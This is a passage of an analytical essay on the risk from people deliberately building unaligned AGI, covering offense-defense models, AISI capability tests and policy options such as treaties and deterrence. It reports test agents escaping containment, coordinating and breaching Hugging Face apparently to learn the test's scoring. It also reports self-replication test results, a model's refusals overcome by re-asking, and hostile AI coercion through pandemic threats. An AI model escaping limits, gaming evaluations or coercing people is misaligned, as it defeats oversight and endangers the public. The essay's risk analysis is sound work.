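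Christiano made the assumption for the sake of argument and listed many ways it could fail. A comment on his post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, groups most of them as cases where some goals are easier to pursue than others. It is easier to build an AI for a goal that anyone can check, such as making money, than for what people would want after careful thought. Institutions have the same difficulty, and simple goals are easier to organise around. Some human values also require people to survive the struggle so that they can decide what to do with the resources they have saved.

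Taylor's argument can also fail because it treats influence as a fixed total, so that one side's loss is always the other's gain. In reality both sides can lose. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* gives an example with players A and B. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

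1. A moves first. It can press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both players. It can also pass or surrender.
2. If A passes, B gets the same choice. If B passes too, each has an even chance of winning.
3. B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
4. For A, pressing is therefore worth 1.8, passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2. So A surrenders.

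Both players have the same button, so A could do anything B does. A gives in because it would much rather lose than see everything ruined, while B does not care which happens. A hostile system could exploit the same difference by threatening to release a pandemic unless people met its demands.

The threat works only if surrender leaves people something worth having. If B's victory meant extinction, A would value it at 0, and pressing the button would be the best choice. A system known to want everyone dead could not bargain this way, but one that offered people a tolerable life under its rule might gain power far out of proportion to its share of resources.

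In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai, one of Christiano's regular critics, argues that an AI built to accept human correction will also go along with human mistakes, and that unaligned AIs could take advantage of those mistakes. In his replies, Christiano says he worries about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Successionists could do this without building anything. A rich sympathiser who gave a hostile system money and data centres would raise q for a build that might otherwise have failed.

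### How the balance shifts with investment

More capable AI on both sides does not simply cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. In their model of hacking, a computer system contains N unknown weaknesses. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs everything he finds. As long as neither has found them all, the attacker can expect to hold

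A × (N − D)/N

weaknesses that still work. The table applies this to a system with 100 weaknesses.

| Weaknesses the defender finds | Left for an attacker who finds as many | Left for an attacker who finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Investment helps the attacker at first, because the two sides are mostly finding different weaknesses. Later it helps the defender, who has by then repaired most of them. If the defender has ten times the attacker's resources, the attacker finds a tenth as many unrepaired weaknesses at every stage, but may need only one. In the last column, the attacker can expect to have about one even after the defender has found 90 of the 100, so the defender has to find nearly all of them to be protected.

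Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of land invasion. As armies grow, the attacker can at first concentrate on gaps, but eventually the defender can hold the whole front. Of the conditions they name as jointly sufficient for this pattern, the most important here are that a fully defended point is safe and that the defender can eventually cover every point. In computing, covering every point requires defenders to find weaknesses faster than programmers introduce new ones. The defender also does better if both sides tend to find the same weaknesses, which could easily happen if the hostile system were an altered version of an AGI that defenders were also using.

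They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Biology may not meet the second condition, because a defender cannot list every possible germ and prepare a vaccine for each one. Protective masks and filtered air work against germs nobody has seen before, so a defender might instead cover all the ways an infection can spread. That would mean equipping buildings and people across the world, which would take much longer than sending out a software update.

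### Tests of copying and hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured some of the abilities a hostile system would need. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The tests use simplified versions of the tasks a system would have to perform to copy itself onto other computers without human help. AISI found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

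A successionist builder could tell the system to copy itself, give it its own parameters and pay for its first servers, so the system would not have to start copying itself spontaneously. Keeping the copies running on other people's machines would be harder. A 60 per cent success rate on simplified tasks does not show that a model could do this. If a real attempt required five such tasks in a row, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, it would succeed about 8 per cent of the time, though a system that could retry failed steps would do better. Size is also an obstacle, because the best models need a lot of hardware for every copy.

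AISI has also measured how long defenders have before the hacking abilities of frontier models reach open-weight models, which anyone can alter. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag on general ability is similar.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a fault in a program, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The upper figure comes from simulated company networks. One of them requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released almost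 seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best model of its time.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that did well on them might still fail against a well-guarded company. But a full run on a network cost only about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused the short tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

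The lag may not stay this short. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match them as quickly. A later test suggests that open models had not yet done so. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tried the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 real weaknesses in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

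### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the limits OpenAI had set and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not deliberately built a hostile system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents, and it had plenty of money and skill to do it. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 agents shared a model and a plan, so their attempts were not independent, and the formula for q would badly misdescribe such an event.

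Detection worked better than containment, but it was slow. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Only on 20 July did OpenAI find that its own agents were probably responsible. It could act against them because they were running under its control. A successionist builder would not help anyone shut his system down, and a system that had already copied itself elsewhere could do a lot in a week.

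### Whether the defenders' lead lasts

The main disagreement is whether defenders' lead in time and resources will outlast the growth in attempts. A lead of several months is enough if defenders can repair a weakness in several weeks. A browser company can send an update to most of its users in days, but a hospital may run old equipment for years. Biological defences take longer still. Even with enormous effort, it took most of a year to get from the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence to the first authorised vaccines.

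Suppose that somebody completes one hostile system in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, and so on, and that q starts at 1 per cent. The result after ten years depends almost entirely on how quickly defence improves.

| Change in q each year | Risk of a catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|
| None | over 99.9 per cent |
| Falls by 30 per cent | about 50 per cent |
| Falls by half | 9.5 per cent |
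| Falls by two-thirds | 3 per cent |

The yearly risk keeps growing if q falls more slowly than the number of attempts rises, however good the defence was at the start, and shrinks if q falls faster. In the last row, the total would never exceed about 3 per cent, even if the process never ended. In reality, the number of attempts would not keep doubling forever, and a system that defenders failed to remove would add to the risk in later years.

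No test measures q. Any value from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 seems defensible for an AGI about as able as skilled people, built after defenders have had stronger aligned systems for several years. Ten such builds would carry a risk of catastrophe between 1 and 63 per cent. A hostile system that appeared within months of the first AGI would meet defenders who had repaired much less, so q could be well above 1 in 10. It could also be that high years later if engineered pathogens were easy to make and very hard to stop.

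## What the estimate implies for strategy

A policy that halves the expected number of deliberate unaligned builds may halve the probability of at least one such build or hardly change it, depending on how large the expected number was to begin with.

| Expected builds at first | Probability of at least one | Probability after halving the expected number | Cut in the expected number needed to reach 5 per cent |
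|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | about 2-fold |
| 1 | 63 per cent | 39 per cent | about 20-fold |
| 4.6 | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | about 90-fold |
| 10 | over 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | about 200-fold |

The expected number of builders who would deliberately create unaligned AGI is probably well below one as long as only a few dozen laboratories can build it. Each successionist whom a laboratory refuses to hire, or whom a friend persuades to change his mind, then reduces the total risk by nearly his whole share. Persuasion is also easier than it might seem, because many successionists want a worthy successor, and a critic need only convince them that nobody can yet tell whether a machine is worthy.

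If the expected number of builds is near one, as it might be with thousands of small groups, halving it still greatly reduces the probability of at least one build. The drop is largest, in percentage points, at about 1.4 expected builds, where halving that number lowers the probability from 75 to 50 per cent.

If the expected number of builds were far above one, persuasion would have to reach almost every would-be builder. For example, if somebody published an AGI that ran on ordinary hardware and ten builds were expected as a result, 199 in every 200 would-be builders would have to give up to reduce the probability of at least one build to 5 per cent.

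Reducing the number of builders may still be worthwhile in that situation, because fewer hostile systems mean fewer attacks. If each system has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting the expected number of builds from ten to five lowers the risk of catastrophe from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Screening can therefore nearly halve that risk even if it hardly changes the probability that at least one system is built.

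### How much time a policy buys

A policy that cannot prevent a build may still delay it. Suppose that 10 actors can build AGI at first, that their number doubles every year, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of completing a deliberate unaligned build. The expected number of builds in the first T years is

0.01 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2.

This reaches three after about 7.7 years, which makes at least one build near-certain. The table shows how different policies would change that date if they applied from the start.

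| Policy | Years until three builds are expected |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7 |
| Halve each actor's yearly chance | 8.7 |
| Cut each actor's yearly chance tenfold | 11.0 |
| Slow the growth in actors to one doubling every two years | 13.4 |
| Stop the number of actors from rising above 100 | 32 |

A tenfold cut in each actor's chance delays the risk by only 3.3 years, because the number of actors grows tenfold in that time. Halving the chance delays it by one doubling time, which is a year in this estimate. Slowing the growth in the number of actors helps more than the tenfold cut, and capping the number helps even more. Policies that limit who can build AGI therefore have an advantage over policies that try to change what builders want, provided the limits hold.

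The value of the extra time depends on how much people use it to improve defences. If a hostile system's chance of causing a catastrophe halved every year as defences improved, a delay of 3.3 years would reduce that chance tenfold. If defences did not improve, the delay would only postpone the danger, although people would still gain those years of life.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", by Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that some technologies call for much stronger controls. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a ball can't be put back once drawn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

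Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A government that learned of this could ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder about the reason for the ban, and some would work out the secret. Someone who disagreed with the ban might also publish the secret, a risk for which Bostrom cites the unilateralist's curse.

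The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
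3. People and states have a wide range of motives, and an apocalyptic residual would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Persuasion and screening act on the third part, but Bostrom expects little from them. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be, and therefore how many people would have to use it to cause a catastrophe. He treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so the number required is about as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100.

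Suppose the residual contains 8,000 people, all of whom would use the weapon, and that anywhere from one to 8,000 users would be enough to devastate civilisation. Halving the residual to 4,000 helps only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000. On a logarithmic scale, that is a small part of the range:

ln 2 / ln 8,000 = 0.69 / 8.99 = 7.7 per cent.

The answer is 10 per cent for a residual of 1,000 people and 5 per cent for a residual of one million, so his two figures cover a wide range of residual sizes.

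One success is enough to create a deliberately unaligned AGI, so the relevant uncertainty is how many successes to expect. If the expected number could be anything from 0.01 to 100, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the probability of at least one success is 56 per cent. Halving the expected number lowers this probability to 49 per cent, and a tenfold cut lowers it to 31 per cent. Halving does less than it would if the expected number were known to be one, because in many of the possible cases the number is so high that halving it makes almost no difference.

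Bostrom makes an exception for the first few years, when a technology may still require rare skills or equipment. Screening applicants to the relevant laboratories more closely could then help substantially and gain time for more lasting measures. He warns that biology laboratories in different countries screen differently, so a dangerous applicant can look for the one with the laxest screening. A successionist engineer could likewise look for the AI laboratory that screens applicants least.

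### Preventive policing and global governance

Deterrence cannot protect a vulnerable world because, by definition, some people would act even if they were certain to be caught. Bostrom therefore turns to the first two parts of the condition. States would need to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and a global authority would need to ensure that every state did so. A country that refused, perhaps out of respect for privacy, could become a haven for the people other states were trying to stop.

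His illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones called a "freedom tag", a name he says is deliberately Orwellian. Software screens the recordings, and human officers review whatever looks suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Whether such a system works depends on how long the forbidden act takes, how visible it is, and how easily observers can tell it from permitted behaviour. Altering a published AGI would be hard to police on all three counts. It might take only days on ordinary servers, and it would look much like the legitimate retraining that companies do. To detect it, the authorities would probably have to inspect what people's computers were doing.

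Tests meant to identify plotters would also flag many innocent people. Suppose that 100,000 people could alter a published AGI and that about three of them would try to make it hostile, in line with the middle estimate of 1 in 30,000. A test that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of innocent people would flag about 1,000 of them, or more than 300 for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after weapons had destroyed a few cities, the public might well support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. A government would find such imprisonment much harder to justify before any disaster.

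He acknowledges that such powers could entrench a despot or an intolerant majority, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger. But he doubts that states can wait for a clear warning, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though this would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". One partial safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use it.

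### Hanson's and Nielsen's replies

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2018 reply to Bostrom, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that individuals and small groups can do ever more damage with bombs, germs or computers, as many people in technology claim. He quotes Sandberg, one of the philosophers who named the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg found that nuclear weapons and AK-47s were about equally lethal per dollar, and he saw no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

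A reader objects that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to make, and says that large numbers of Soviet weapons were left unguarded after the Soviet Union collapsed. The objection is especially strong for AI, because anyone who downloads a published AGI gets the result of an enormous investment for almost nothing. The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that small groups are already much more dangerous than they used to be, but it is weak evidence about a technology that does not yet exist.

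Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". People can cite extreme and unlikely disasters to argue for more government or less, since global tyranny is also an extreme outcome, and it is very hard to weigh one against the other. He thinks Bostrom looks harder for overlooked benefits of stronger governance than for overlooked harms. Hanson would make governments better at their work before giving them more power.

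In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the danger more seriously but shares the unease about the proposed remedy. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make ruin nearly inevitable, even if government stays as weak as it is now. Nielsen, a scientist, says he implicitly assumed a friendly world for most of his life and now has doubts. He thinks many technology enthusiasts make the same assumption without defending it.

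To show how a vulnerable world could look safe, he describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Fire would be almost unknown there, and its inhabitants would need to know a good deal of chemistry to suspect that a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. He has not checked the chemistry in detail. The example shows that a long history without disaster would not prove a world safe, but it gives no reason to think that ours is vulnerable.

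Nielsen suspects that there are alternatives to mass surveillance. If surveillance proves necessary, he wants researchers to ask whether they could design a "provably beneficial" form of it, with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic acts and leave other liberties intact. He argues that making AI provably safe helps only if good actors build it, a point that applies directly to successionists. He is somewhat hopeful because past surveillance systems were badly designed, with little outside oversight and no competition, which leaves obvious improvements to try. Nobody has yet shown that a provably beneficial system is possible.

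### Strategies by the input they change

The main proposals for dealing with the spread of dangerous AI act on different parts of the calculation.

| Strategy | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Persuasion and screening | m, the share who would try |
| A pivotal act | N, the number of capable actors, which falls almost to one |
| A treaty limiting computing power and research | N, by keeping AGI from being built or becoming cheap |
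| Deterrence between states | whether governments attempt to build superintelligence |
| Nonproliferation | N, and also s, the chance that an attempt succeeds |
| Adaptation | q, the chance that a hostile system causes a catastrophe |

### A pivotal act

Yudkowsky's usual example of how an aligned AGI might stop all other builders is a system that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, though he says he would not actually want anyone to do this. Such a pivotal act would stop even builders who could not be deterred, because they could not build AGI without chips. But people can make new chips, so whoever carried out the act would have to keep preventing others from building AGI, possibly forever.

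Stopping every builder who would deliberately create unaligned AGI would require enormous power. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a school of thought which holds that the first actor to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. On this view, the winner could use threats or military force to shut down all other AI programmes, which would make its dominance permanent. The paper adds that even a democratic winner might not stay democratic, because anyone who controlled the system could ignore courts and elections, and an engineer could seize control through a hidden back door.

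After a pivotal act, the risk from successionists would therefore come from inside the winning project. If only one AGI project remained, a single successionist engineer with access to it could do more harm than thousands of amateurs with servers.

### A treaty

The most detailed proposal for a treaty is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence before anyone has an AGI that can automate AI research. The halt might last for decades.

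- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Some published models, such as DeepSeek-R1, already used about four times that much.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring, while smaller runs are free of both.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- States prohibit research that would make general AI more capable or would undermine the monitoring.

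If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip limit therefore makes it very hard to build a dangerous system in secret, as long as such systems require large training runs.

The limit on research exists because that condition may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as in the lowest of the earlier estimates, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would fit under the 10²⁴ threshold in a little over four years. Ordinary home computers would eventually be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, few enough to interview and to protect as whistleblowers.

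The treaty could stop a builder who can't be deterred, because it denies people the means to build AGI. It would have to come before anyone published an AGI, since a limit on training does little about a model that people already have. How many countries take part also matters. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years.

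They accept that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The comparison is strongest if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. Someone who expects slower progress, or many competing systems, has less reason to accept decades of restrictions. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose reaching one in stages.

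### Deterrence and nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) think a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert interference and escalating to missile strikes on data centres if necessary.

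*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that threats to attack AGI laboratories could escalate into war. If laboratories became very good at resisting sabotage and cyberattacks, missiles would be the only credible threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

MAIM is meant to deter governments that want to survive, so it has little to offer against a successionist who would welcome the outcome those governments fear. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this difference and warn that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI without safeguards. Because they consider rogue actors "less predictable" than states, they would limit what those actors are able to do.

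The first control is on chips. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check that the chips stayed where their owners said they were, and the chips could disable themselves if moved to another country. The second is on the parameters of the most dangerous models, which companies would have to protect from theft and would not publish. The last is on the models in use, which would need safeguards against misuse.

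Nonproliferation controls do not depend on a builder's fear of punishment, and they do not affect most users of AI. They also keep the most powerful systems with a few states and companies, which would go on making them more powerful. The controls slow the growth in N, and the earlier table suggests that this can gain more time than making each attempt less likely. But they protect less each year as weaker hardware becomes sufficient to build AGI.

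### Adaptation

If the ability to build AGI will spread anyway, governments can use the time before it does to make the world harder to attack. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued for this in 2025, calling the interval between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes a similar idea called d/acc, which calls for faster work on defensive and decentralised technology. Bostrom's older principle of differential technological development also recommends speeding up protective inventions and slowing dangerous ones.

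Adaptation does not require anyone to identify the successionist or change his mind. Cleaner indoor air, for example, protects people from a pathogen regardless of who made it. Adaptation also restricts liberty the least and concentrates the least power, although some measures, such as screening DNA orders, involve monitoring.

The main doubt is whether the buffer is long enough. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. They also say that attackers may be ahead for a time even where defence would eventually win. The calculation doesn't settle whether the buffer is long enough, because that depends on q, the input with the least evidence.

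Defences also need funding, and Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. He considers an "AI danger tax" on companies whose products cause harm, including harm from open models they release. Such a tax might discourage a company from publishing an AGI, and so reduce N. Nielsen concedes that anonymous groups with little money would be harder to deal with, and a tax would do little to deter a successionist.

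### Policy in late 2026

Governments had taken some steps towards nonproliferation by November 2026, but none towards a halt. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the United States, Britain, Japan, India and six other countries agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. Such cooperation could slow the growth in N if it prevented the smuggling of chips and the theft of unpublished models, but it would not restrict models that companies chose to publish.

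Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the two countries would hold talks by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, though VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet working. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements are not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement. They are meant to reduce misunderstandings between governments. One country might mistake an attack by a successionist builder's system for an attack by the other, and a warning channel could then prevent a war even if it did not prevent the attack.

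The US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. At the same summit, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on superintelligence, but the president's position makes a treaty like MIRI's very unlikely while he holds office.

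### The curse among people who want to prevent a build

People who want to stop successionists can also act alone and be wrong. Suppose that four laboratories could each carry out a pivotal act, and that the harm from it would be about as large as a typical error in judging its value. The original model of the curse then gives about an even chance that at least one laboratory goes ahead. That laboratory would probably be the one that most overrated the danger from others, or its own ability to use the power well.

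Estimates of m could easily cause such an error. Suppose ten governments make separate estimates, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The highest of the ten will typically be about 1 in 1,900, roughly 16 times the middle of the range. If each government acts on its own estimate, the government with the highest one decides for all of them.

In 2022 Critch criticised plans for a pivotal act on related grounds. He argued that a group planning to impose its idea of safety on the world would alarm everyone else and make cooperation harder long before it had an AGI. Rivals cannot tell whether a laboratory's intentions are good, and they have reason to resist it either way.

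The principle of conformity suits preventers much better than successionists, because preventers mostly share an aim, are few in number, and can usually identify one another. A laboratory considering a pivotal act should ask why the others have declined, and treat their restraint as evidence that it has made a mistake. Requiring every state's consent to a treaty would create the opposite problem, because the least willing state could block one that nearly all the others rightly wanted. MIRI's plan is meant to avoid this by starting with two powerful countries and putting pressure on the rest.

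Fear of other builders can also make careful ones hurry. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy AGI, where a catastrophe would hurt both equally no matter who caused it. In a simplified example, the winner's prize is worth 10, deploying costs 1, and the loser gets nothing. Whoever deploys first has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 100.

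- A player who deploys first can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13.
- A player who waits while the other deploys can expect −0.2 × 100 = −20.

Deploying first is better by 7, although both results are terrible. If the harm from the catastrophe were 1,000 instead, the results would be −193 and −200, and the difference would still be 7. The harm cancels out of the comparison, so increasing it does not discourage either player from deploying first. Tan concludes that waiting offers no protection from a rival's mistakes.

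If a player also thinks it is more careful than its rival, the loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, and the larger that loss, the better racing looks. With a 10 per cent risk for itself and 20 per cent for the rival, deploying first is better by 18 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and by 108 if it means a loss of 1,000. Almost every laboratory believes it is more careful than its rivals, and a successionist is the most careless rival it could imagine.

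The argument assumes that the rival will deploy soon if the player waits. If both held back, each would get zero, which is far better than −13. Tan cites another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable if the players choose it before the race begins and the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. A small successionist group is also unlikely to be racing the leading laboratories, since it would have to wait until AGI became cheap. In the illustration with 10 actors at the start, that leaves several years after the first AGI to act. A laboratory is therefore wrong to cite successionists as its reason for hurrying to build the first AGI, because the danger they pose comes later.

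Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's prize so that developers lose less by coming second. Both remedies could slow a race between companies or states that want to survive and prosper. Neither would change a successionist's decision, because he is not competing for the prize and may count the catastrophe as a success.
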